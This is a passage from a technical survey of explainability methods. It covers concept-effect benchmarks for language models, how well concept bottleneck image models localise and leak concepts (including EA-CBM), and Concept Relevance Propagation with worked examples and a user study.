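Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average them over texts. For the two datasets with demographic concepts, they also calculate the concept's effect on the true label in the simulation.

| | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | Nurse: race | Nurse: gender | Nurse: age |
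|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the simulation | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o mostly reacted less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models did. Toker and colleagues think the likely cause is that the models' developers trained them against bias. Other explanations are possible, since these two models never saw the simulation's labels and so had no chance to learn its invented rules. In the nurse interviews, Llama-3.1 responded just as weakly to the nurse's department (0.23) as to gender. GPT-4o also reacted little to certificates and voluntary work on CVs, and it reacted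 more strongly to a nurse's race than any other model did.

The figures also do not directly measure discrimination. In the CV simulation, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it, so a model that ignored gender but rewarded degrees would still show an effect of gender.

### What the reference effects depend on

Toker and colleagues argue that the causal graph doesn't have to match the real world, because an explanation should describe what the model does, whether the model learned real causes or spurious correlations. That justifies using an invented graph, but the graph still determines which concepts change together. If it had no arrow from education to voluntary work, the reference effect of education could differ for the same CV and the same GPT-4o. The reference is a total effect, so it doesn't isolate the model's response to the changed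 concept. A method can therefore score lower because it lacks the graph, even if it correctly predicts how the model's output changes when only education changes.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to learn a causal graph from the language model instead of choosing one. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, labels them in each text, and rewrites the texts one concept at a time. The method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others do. A search algorithm then finds a graph that fits the resulting labels and predictions. They apply this procedure to three newer models, partly on LIBERTy's medical posts. But the same model labels the concepts, writes the texts and makes the predictions, and no true graph exists to check the result against.

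The synthetic texts do not always convey their assigned concept values. Thirteen people checked samples and found 94.2% of the values stated or implied, but only 84.7% in the CVs. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. GPT-4o also changes more than the concepts, even with the template and persona fixed. In the nurse interview printed in the paper, the man first trained for a higher licence and later chose a lower one, while his female counterpart trained for the lower one from the start. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so the reference effect is exact by their definition, but it still includes the effect of such incidental changes on the explained model's output.

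### Scores for single words

Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy evaluates word-level attributions. Wu and colleagues came close to connecting these attributions to concept effects. They computed Integrated Gradients for individual words, letting the gradient pass only through the activations reserved for one concept. In their example review, "loud" received the most negative score for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" received high positive scores for service. "Delicious" also scored for service, which they regard as a mistake. They did not compare these word scores with the effects of the human edits.

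*Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (2026) describes a word-level test with a known answer. The researchers insert a confounder into review data and train a model designed to control for it. They then use attention (the weights with which a language model combines information from different words) to list the words that are influential in this model but not in an ordinary one, and count how many belong to the confounder. The test checks whether the method identifies the right words, but not whether their scores match the size of an effect.

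Comparing word scores with LIBERTy's reference effects would require adding up the scores of the words that express a concept. These words are easy to find in a review that describes a rude waiter. A review that doesn't mention the service has none, but adding a mention of a friendly waiter could still change its rating. When a master's degree also brings experience and voluntary work, the words about education account for only part of the degree's effect.

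## Whether a bottleneck concept uses the right part of the image

It is easier to check where a model found a concept in a photograph than in a review, because most visual concepts have a location in the image. If a bottleneck model predicts that a bird has red legs, the evidence should come from the legs. The model computes a separate number for each concept, so an analyst can draw a heatmap for "leg colour" in the same way as for a class. But, like the model that judged the cormorant's back, it may have recognised the species first and predicted the usual colour for that species.

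### Heatmaps for single concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew such heatmaps for models trained on the CUB bird photographs, using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For "wing pattern", the average of the heatmaps for solid, spotted and striped wings covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods marked the leg. The heatmaps missed the named part even on training images for which the models predicted the concept correctly. But the paper gives only a few examples and no count of how often this happened.

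Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the distance from each body part, which CUB marks with a point, to the highest-scoring pixel of the concept's heatmap. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. The plain gradient gave a similar distance, and Integrated Gradients was about a third further off for most parts. The model had predicted 96.85% of the concept values correctly, but its heatmaps usually covered the whole bird, and the eyes often scored highest. On one wren, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had almost identical heatmaps, so the model had probably used the same pixels for both.

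The study also traced the class score back to the concepts, which made it end-to-end. For a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed to the correct answer, and the largest contribution, from white upperparts, was only 6.04%. In two of the four models, concepts predicted as present often counted against the class, while absent ones counted for it, which Furby and colleagues could not explain.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) found the same weakness in recent models. It measured the share of each heatmap's total that fell inside the annotated part. This share was about 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, two collections of photographs with outlined object parts. The models still predicted the concepts very accurately. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the size of the parts, since a heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 5% for a part that covers 5% of it.

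### Covering parts of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing heatmap methods might be ill-suited to bottleneck models. The distances in the 2023 study depended on the heatmap method, which supports this suspicion, and heatmaps have failed other tests too. *CBM-Bench* partly addresses the problem by using three methods, all of which gave low scores, but doing without heatmaps is a better solution.

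In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered images to test whether a model respects a concept's locality, meaning that its prediction of the concept depends only on the region that determines the concept. In one test, they blacked out either that region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the predicted value changed on its scale from 0 to 1.

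| Images | Relevant region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

For the birds, covering one part rather than another made almost no difference. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail hidden, probably from the body or head. Newer bottleneck models changed less when parts were covered, but they relied no more on the relevant part. For example, ProbCBM's output changed by 0.008 and 0.007 on the birds.

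A harsher test searched for the change outside a concept's region that would alter the prediction most. In the drawn images, each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the shape at one position gave no clue to the others. The networks identified every shape correctly, yet changes elsewhere in the image could move a prediction by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. These changes were patterns built to mislead the network. When the researchers simply covered another shape, the seven-layer network's prediction moved by only 0.052. The harsher test therefore shows more about how the network can be misled than about which parts of the image it normally uses.

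### Whether the labels are at fault

The models may also use the wrong region because they can fit their training data without using the right one. Raman and colleagues prove that if some concepts largely determine another, a model can predict that concept with few errors without using its region. This can easily happen on CUB, because bottleneck models usually train on the same attribute labels for every image of a species.

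*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with 10,000 images of three playing cards. The concepts were the 52 cards, and the class was the type of poker hand. When the cards varied freely, LRP usually placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the right card. An even spread would have placed a third on each card.

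They then fixed the cards for each type of hand. The two, three and four of hearts now always appeared together, so the network could use any of them to predict all three. It predicted 99.99% of the concept values correctly, but most heatmaps no longer marked the right card. One exception was the four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand.

The experiment shows that at least one heatmap method can find the right region when a bottleneck model uses it, and that concept accuracy can't show when the model doesn't use it. Cards are an easy case, though, because they don't overlap and every concept labelled as present is visible.

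### Leakage

A concept can draw on the right region and still pass on information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using a single concept, "bone spurs", whose heatmap lies entirely on the knee joint. Spurs occur only in grades 2 and 3, so a yes-or-no output could only separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 and 3. But if the model outputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the four grades, a cut-off at 0.5 identifies spurs correctly every time, and the head can also use the score to predict the exact grade. If a doctor then confirms the spurs in a grade 2 knee by changing 0.6 to 1, the head will probably predict grade 3.

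Margeloiu and colleagues found something similar in real knee X-rays. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared them with a model that received that concept's true value. When they trained the two halves of the bottleneck model together, the error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true value. A single predicted concept therefore gave the head more useful information than the concept's true value did. It was also nearly as useful as all ten concepts together, which gave an error of 0.42. When they trained the head separately on true concept values, the error was 0.58 to 0.79, so the advantage mostly disappeared. Koh and colleagues had proposed both ways of training.

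*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which trains each concept's number to predict the concept but doesn't penalise other information in that number. In the worst case, the number could encode the entire image.

Their clearest example uses computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The model had to name one of four shapes from concepts that covered only the object's colour and size, which are nearly useless for the task. An ordinary bottleneck model still named the shape correctly every time. The researchers added a penalty that pulls the number for each concept towards a fixed value, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With a strong penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

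The effect was smaller on natural images. The strong penalty reduced accuracy on CUB from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by how much the concept numbers reduced uncertainty about attributes left out of the concept list, beyond what the true concepts revealed. Leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%. They consider the lower accuracy appropriate because an incomplete list of concepts should limit what a model can predict.

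Reducing leakage doesn't ensure that a concept uses the right part of the image. In a later comparison of bottleneck models, this method's heatmaps fell on the right bird part 36.0% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ordinary joint training.

### Training a concept together with its location

That comparison comes from Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, which introduces EA-CBM, short for Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model. It builds the heatmap into the calculation of the concept. The image part of CLIP divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and gives each cell p a list of 1,024 numbers, F(p). Each concept c has a learned filter w_c of the same length and a constant b_c. The filter produces an evidence map, and the average of that map is the concept's score:

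e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

z_c = average of e_c(p) over all cells

The model then standardises each concept score, by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, and adds up the results with a separate weight for each class:

s_y = Σ a_{y,c} · (z_c − μ_c) / σ_c + d_y

In an invented example, a map has four cells, whose values for "beak" are 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The concept's score is their average, 0.9, and the first cell contributes 0.75 of it. If the training average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the standardised score is 2. With a weight of 1.5 for "finch", the beak concept adds 3 to the finch score. A user can therefore trace a class score to concepts and each concept to places in the image.

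These equations do not require the evidence for the beak concept to lie on the beak. To encourage this, Yan and colleagues use three additional losses and annotated regions, which are needed only in training.

**Region-filter matching** averages the cell values inside the annotated beak and compares the average with every concept's filter. The loss is low when the beak's own filter is the closest match. This discourages the beak filter from responding to something that often appears with a beak, such as an eye.

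**Spatial grounding** rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalises it outside. The two areas count equally whatever their size, so that the background doesn't dominate the loss when the part is small.

**Matched perturbation** tests what the score depends on. CLIP's image part is a transformer, a network that mixes information between cells at each layer, so the cell over the beak may also contain information about the wings. A map can therefore peak on the beak while the score depends on something else. The method blurs the beak and compares the change in score with the change from blurring control regions in the same image, because damage anywhere in an image can lower a score. The control regions are other annotated parts of similar size, or copies of the beak's outline moved elsewhere on the bird.

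If Δ is the change in the concept's score, the main term of this loss is

softplus(0.25 − (Δ_control − Δ_target))

where softplus is a smooth version of "the value if positive, otherwise zero". Suppose blurring the beak lowers the score by 0.6 and blurring a patch of wing lowers it by 0.1. The difference is 0.5, well above the margin of 0.25, so the penalty is small. If both changes lowered the score by 0.3, the difference would be zero and the penalty larger. Two further terms push the score down when the target is blurred and keep it steady when a control is blurred. Without them, the model could satisfy the main term just by raising its score for control images.

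### Localisation results

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other bottleneck models, all built on the same version of CLIP, on six datasets with annotated regions. They made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each concept and centred a 90 × 90 pixel window on its peak. The window counts as a hit if it touches the annotated region or, for CUB, contains the part's marked point. The table gives the percentage of hits. The first two columns of results average three runs, and the other two come from single runs.

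| Dataset | Best other model | EA-CBM | No region losses | Concept labels and regions for 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 56.0 | 83.2 | 39.9 | 68.8 |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 59.5 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 80.9 |
| MonuMAI (building façades) | 64.5 | 91.0 | 49.2 | 67.9 |
| FunnyBirds (computer-drawn birds) | 88.2 | 99.4 | 33.2 | 98.4 |
| CUB (bird photographs) | 56.2 | 98.4 | 17.8 | 85.5 |
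| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 99.9 | 64.8 | 99.8 |

EA-CBM beat the best other model by 8.6 to 42.2 points. In single runs, removing all three region losses lowered its score by 35.1 to 80.6 points, while class accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on five datasets. The exception was MonuMAI, where accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the losses, a difference of about five of the 321 test images. So a model can classify equally well whether or not its heatmaps lie on the named parts. The built-in map doesn't help by itself, since EA-CBM without the region losses scored below all twelve competitors on Pascal-Part, FunnyBirds and CUB.

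Annotating 5% of the training images (200 photographs for CUB and 53 for MonuMAI) was enough to beat every competitor on every dataset, and class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated model. But the model predicted concepts less accurately when the other images had no concept labels. On MonuMAI, average precision for the concepts fell from 81.5% to 47.2%. It fell only to 77.2% when the researchers kept all concept labels and removed just the regions from 95% of the images, so most of the drop came from the missing concept labels.

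### Whether the concept depends on the region

The removal test checks, without a heatmap, whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. Yan and colleagues replaced the concept's region with a plain average colour, did the same to equally large control patches on the same object, and counted how often the score fell further for the real region. If location made no difference, this would happen about half the time. On CUB, the removal and heatmap tests gave conflicting results.

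| Region losses used (CUB) | Heatmap hits | Score fell further for the real region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved the heatmaps almost perfectly onto the named parts, but the concepts depended on those parts hardly more than before. With the perturbation loss alone, the concepts responded to the right part, but most of their heatmaps peaked elsewhere. This supports the old complaint that heatmaps can fail to show what a model relies on, at least for Grad-CAM on the last layer of a transformer, where a cell's position no longer shows which pixels its numbers came from. The competing models' low heatmap scores therefore don't prove that those models relied on the wrong part.

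Across the six datasets, the full model passed the removal test for 78.2% to 100% of the image-concept pairs, compared with 51.3% to 92.6% for the three competitors tested. This is better evidence than the heatmap scores, but the model had been trained on a similar task that used blur instead of a plain colour. Removing the real region lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the smallest fall, the model could evidently still infer most concepts from the rest of the image.

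### Two other ways to add locations

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also produces a map for each concept, then uses class weights to take a weighted sum of the maps, which gives a heatmap for the class. It uses no annotated regions, but a loss encourages each location to respond to few concepts. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlined attributes, it predicted concepts more accurately than the best competitor (90.2% against 85.7%). A larger share of its highlighted area fell inside the right region (44.6% against 39.3%), but the overlap between the two was slightly lower (16.2% against 17.1%).

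In SL-CBM, the map also doesn't fully determine the concept, because the model combines the map with a summary of the whole image before classifying. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, SL-CBM scored between 24.3% and 66.7% on heatmap hits, below the best competitor on every dataset.

Prototype-grounded concept models restrict what the model can use. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026), a segmentation network, which outlines objects or regions, first cuts the image into parts. The model matches each part, with everything else masked out, to one of a set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. The part then takes on the concepts listed for that prototype. A user can check, for instance, that every prototype listed under "brown hair" shows brown hair. Because the model passes only yes-or-no concepts to the head,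 it also blocks the kind of leakage in the arthritis example.

Users can repair such a model by editing its list of prototypes. When a model was trained on coloured digits with deliberately wrong labels, correcting the mislabelled prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. Concept accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary bottleneck model's on faces (78.5% compared with 81.3%) and level with it on birds. But for the birds, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as one part, so the model could infer "tail colour" from elsewhere in the image. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more pictures to check.

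Yan and colleagues found that this model had fewer heatmap hits than EA-CBM on all six datasets and passed the removal test less often. On a second measure, the average size of the fall relative to the effect of the controls, it scored higher than EA-CBM on three datasets.

### What the score accepts and what the regions assume

The heatmap score is lenient about where the peak falls. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the window covers 16% of the picture, and a peak can lie 45 pixels to the side of a region and still count. In each of the six examples that Yan and colleagues print, at least one competing model gets a hit with a peak outside the region. They acknowledge that the score is an upper bound on how often the peak lies inside. EA-CBM's peaks were inside the region in all six. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, where the window helps most, EA-CBM scored 83.8%, while the three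 competitors shown scored between 38.8% and 52.1%. It would be useful to know how often each model's peaks fall inside the region across the full test sets.

A bigger problem is that EA-CBM's training almost directly optimizes the heatmap being scored. In EA-CBM, the concept's score is the average of w_c · F(p) + b_c over all cells, so the gradient that Grad-CAM uses is the same at every cell, w_c divided by the number of cells. Apart from a constant factor, the heatmap is therefore the positive part of w_c · F(p), which is the evidence map without b_c. Spatial grounding trains the evidence map to be positive inside the region and negative outside. A high score on new photographs shows that the model learned to place its map in the region, but most competitors had no such training. For competitors that classify from a summary of the whole image, the heatmap also comes from an earlier layer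 and describes the calculation less directly.

Outlining parts takes time, but a model can learn to locate them fairly well from a few annotations. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird attribute to a body part in advance and learns where the parts are from marked points. With points on well under 1% of the training images, its pointing accuracy was about three-quarters of what it was with points on all of them.

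Even when annotation takes less work, someone has to decide beforehand where the evidence belongs. On CUB, 34 of the 312 attributes, such as the bird's size and overall shape, have no region because they describe the whole animal. In medicine, a disease might leave a useful sign outside the area that a doctor outlined, and these losses would train the model to ignore it. An outline also doesn't specify which evidence inside it the model should use. The region for a cormorant's back includes any green reflection that falls there, so the evidence map could lie exactly on the back while "green back" still responded to light from the water.

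## Concept Relevance Propagation, one heatmap for each concept

Concept Relevance Propagation explains a network that already exists, instead of training a new one to find each concept in a marked region. It can locate concepts because the inner layers of many image networks preserve information about location. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and the outputs of each filter form a grid called a channel. If each channel detects one concept, an analyst can explain a prediction by calculating how much each channel contributed and which pixels that contribution came from. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this without retraining the network or labelling any concepts.

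### Splitting a heatmap by channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. The amount that arrives at a unit is the unit's relevance. LRP divides it among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each one added. If unit j computes the sum zⱼ from inputs aᵢ with weights wᵢⱼ, then input i receives

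Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of input i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds into. The shares at each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance in a layer stays the same from layer to layer. At the pixels, LRP has added together the relevance from every channel, so the heatmap can't show which channel it came from.

CRP adds one step at a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero. It then continues back to the pixels as usual, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone. Repeating this for the other channels splits the ordinary heatmap into one part per channel.

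A small invented network with three inputs and two concepts shows the whole calculation:

c₁ = x₁ + x₂

c₂ = x₂ + x₃

y = 2c₁ − c₂

If every input is 1, the concepts c₁ and c₂ both equal 2 and the output is 4 − 2 = 2. c₁ contributed 4 to the output, so its relevance is (4 / 2) × 2 = 4. c₂ contributed −2, so its relevance is −2. To make the heatmap for c₁, CRP sets the relevance of c₂ to zero and divides the 4 equally between x₁ and x₂, since each contributed half of c₁. For c₂, it sets the relevance of c₁ to zero and gives −1 each to x₂ and x₃.

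| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| c₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Input score | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The rows for c₁ and c₂ are the two concept heatmaps, and the bottom row is the ordinary LRP heatmap. The concept scores add up to the output, 2, and so do the input scores. The ordinary heatmap gives x₂ a score of 1 without showing that x₂ adds 2 through c₁ and subtracts 1 through c₂. This makes x₂ look half as important as x₁, although both contribute equally to c₁.

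With concept scores, people also don't have to add up the relevance in areas of a heatmap visually, which they did badly in the caption experiment. In one photograph of a dog, the eye stood out in the ordinary heatmap because its relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, but the channel for fur had a larger total, spread over much more of the picture. Achtibat and colleagues also add up each channel's relevance within small patches of the image and colour each patch by its strongest channel. They call this map a concept atlas.

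### When the sums are exact

The sums in the table are exact because the network has no constant terms, no sum zⱼ is zero, and all the relevance passes through the two concepts. Most real networks have constant terms, called biases. Suppose the first concept were c₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2. Then c₁ would equal 4, the output would be 6, and the relevance of c₁ would be 8. Together, x₁ and x₂ would supply only half of c₁, so they would receive 2 each. The other 4 would belong to the constant and never reach an input.

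A common version of LRP also enlarges the denominator slightly to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, so the shares add up to a little less than 1. Connections that skip layers cause a larger shortfall. In a ResNet34, a network with many such connections, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average and another about 0.6%. The channel scores in layers like these account for only part of the output.

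In a nonlinear network, a concept's score can differ from the effect of removing the concept, even when the sums still hold. Most nonlinear networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. LRP passes relevance unchanged through an active ReLU and sends none through one that outputs zero. In the linear network above, setting c₁ to zero lowers the output from 2 to −2, a drop of 4 that matches its score. If the output goes through a ReLU, so that y = max(0, 2c₁ − c₂), the table stays the same and c₁ still scores 4, but setting c₁ to zero lowers the output only from 2 to 0. Concept scores in a nonlinear network therefore divide up the output the network gave, but don't show what the output would have been without a concept.

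The table also depends on the rule for dividing relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use different rules in different layers to reduce noise. In the first convolutional layer, the rule gives every connected input an equal share, whatever its value or weight. This smooths the heatmap, so its finest details don't reliably show how much each pixel contributed.

### Choosing example images by relevance

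A heatmap for channel 210 doesn't show what the channel detects. The usual way to find out is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, usually the correct one. They crop each image to the area that can affect the channel and black out the parts where the channel's heatmap is weak.

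The two choices can differ because a strongly active channel may contribute nothing to the prediction. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, a₁ − 2a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of channels 1 and 2. One image gives activations of 5 and 4, so the unit outputs 0 and channel 1 gets no relevance through it. Another image gives 2 and 0, so the unit outputs 2 and can pass relevance back. Choosing by activation would pick the first image to illustrate channel 1, while choosing by relevance would pick the second.

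In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the images that most activated one channel showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The channel was most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the alligator picture where it mattered most, but only the 27th for the ambulance picture that activated it most. The artichokes and alligators share a coarse pattern, but the network mainly used that pattern to recognise reptiles. Activation still shows what else can activate the channel, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most activating images and those where the channel is most relevant.

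### A woodpecker and a watermark

In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head, with its black eye and red stripe. It didn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. CRP divided the relevance among channels of a ResNet34 trained on bird photographs. Achtibat and colleagues used the example images to name the five most relevant channels in one layer: two for dots, one for a red spot, one for black eyes and one for stripes. The dots were on the body and the stripes on the wings, and the dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The "red spot" channel also picked up a red stripe in the tail.

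This explanation is much more specific than the heatmap, but it doesn't prove that the network would fail to recognise a flicker without dots. Achtibat and colleagues tested a claim of this kind on a photograph of a safe. The heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They added up each channel's relevance within the band to find the channels that responded to it. The images that activated these channels most suggested thin white strokes, but the images in which the channels were most relevant showed written characters.

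They then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero one by one and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. For a photograph of a man in swimming trunks, however, the most relevant channels responded to his skin, his hair and the water, and switching off the channels for bare skin quickly lowered the confidence in "swimming trunks". CRP found suspicious evidence in both cases, but only the ablation showed how much the prediction depended on it.

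When Achtibat and colleagues searched for other classes that used one of the watermark channels, they found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the channel would therefore remove some useful evidence along with the watermark.

A broader test used 250 random images and a late layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels reduced the network's confidence by 95% on average. When the least relevant channels were switched off first, confidence stayed high until only a few channels were left. This is good evidence that the relevance ranking reflects what the network uses. But 100 channels on average were needed to account for 95% of the positive relevance, far more than the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues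 considered the limit for human readers, so an explanation that shows only the top five leaves out a good deal.

### What people learned from the explanations

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use CRP to detect a known flaw. They trained two versions of VGG-16. In the first version's training data, only images from 30 classes had a thick black border, so the border helped identify the class. In the second's, every image had the border, so it didn't help. Cropping the border out of the test images lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

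The study had 125 participants from Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 images with explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
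| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People using Integrated Gradients did close to guessing but were very confident, as in Kim and colleagues' caption study. CRP was clearly the most useful method, although people found it the least clear. Its users recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time when it was real, but they also reported an influence in 27.4% of the cases where there was none.

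The study doesn't show which part of the CRP explanation helped. Participants in the CRP group saw four concepts, each with its own heatmap, example images and a written label, while those in the other groups saw one heatmap per image. The labels were suggested by MILAN, a program that describes sets of images in words, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a border, a participant could answer correctly without understanding the heatmap. A fairer test would give one group the separate heatmaps without labels and another the labels without heatmaps. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ when the flaw is unknown.

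### Channels that respond to several things

CRP can compute a heatmap for any channel, whether or not the channel represents anything a person would recognise. It produces one heatmap per concept only if each channel represents one concept, which isn't true of the channel that responded to both cars and coarse patterns. That channel's heatmap would be correct for a picture of an alligator, but a user who had named the channel "cars" would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Choosing examples separately for each class reduces the risk, because the examples for "alligator" would then show scales, but it doesn't help when both of a channel's concepts affect the same class.

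A concept can also be spread over several channels, as the watermark was. If ten channels each carry a tenth of the evidence for stripes, none of them may rank among the top five, even if stripes matter most. Analysts can group channels that are active in the same places. Achtibat and colleagues found a group that all responded to buttons or keys, but the network used them differently. Round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while the channel for rectangular keyboard keys did the reverse. Merging them into one "buttons" concept would have hidden this difference. CRP can handle sets of channels as easily as single ones, but the analyst has to decide which channels belong together.

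Someone also has to name each channel from its example images. Achtibat and colleagues call their names subjective and admit that the images misled them. In one set, they noticed a red dot on a bird's head, but cropping and masking the images showed that the channel was responding to the stripes on its breast. In a dataset of only birds, the examples may share a species, a colour and a pose, so it's hard to tell which one the channel detects. Adding pictures of other things made the common property easier to see. For a koala, four of the five most relevant channels highlighted the face, but the researchers couldn't say with confidence what each one detected.

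### Starting from a concept the user defines

The naming problem disappears if the user starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations, as in TCAV. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) keeps this approach but drops TCAV's requirement that a flat boundary separate examples with the concept from those without it. A network can distinguish tigers, lions, cows and zebras without putting the striped animals on one side of a flat boundary. It may place tigers and zebras in separate clusters, with lions and cows in between.

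Their method measures how close an image's activations h are to each set of examples:

ρ(h) = average similarity to examples with the concept − average similarity to examples without it

The similarity falls with distance, so ρ is positive near any cluster of striped animals. A classifier with a curved boundary then marks out the region of activations where the concept is present. TCAR, the equivalent of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside this region.

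Crabbé and van der Schaar locate the concept in an image by applying an attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients, to ρ instead of the class score. The heatmap shows which pixels make the activations resemble those of striped things, so it explains how the network detects stripes but not whether stripes affect the prediction. CRP's heatmaps explain both, because CRP propagates relevance back from the class score.

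The TCAR score has the same limitation. On the bird photographs, it correlated at 0.86 with the share of each species that had an attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as evidence of better explanations, but a score can match the data closely without showing much about what the network uses. Of the vertical coloured bars, 90% were green. If the activations recorded colour accurately, TCAR would give "green" a score of 0.9 for "vertical", even for a network that ignored colour in its predictions.

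The evidence for the concept heatmaps is also indirect. They correlated little with the heatmaps for the class score, and heatmaps for related concepts, such as loops and curves in handwritten digits, were similar (a correlation of 0.71). This suggests that the heatmaps are specific to the concept. But noise could also produce a low correlation with the class heatmaps, so comparing the concept heatmaps with regions marked as showing the concept would be more convincing.

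### Combining channels under a name, and transformers

In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) combine named concepts with a measure of their effect on the prediction. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a small network on its activations to reproduce the list of numbers that CLIP computes for the same image. Since CLIP can compare such a list with any phrase, the user can type "blue feather" and get a score for that concept without providing examples.

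The method locates the concept by applying Grad-CAM to the concept's score instead of the class score, so the heatmap is a weighted sum of channels. It measures the concept's contribution by how far the class score falls as it masks, one by one, the channels that matter most to the concept.

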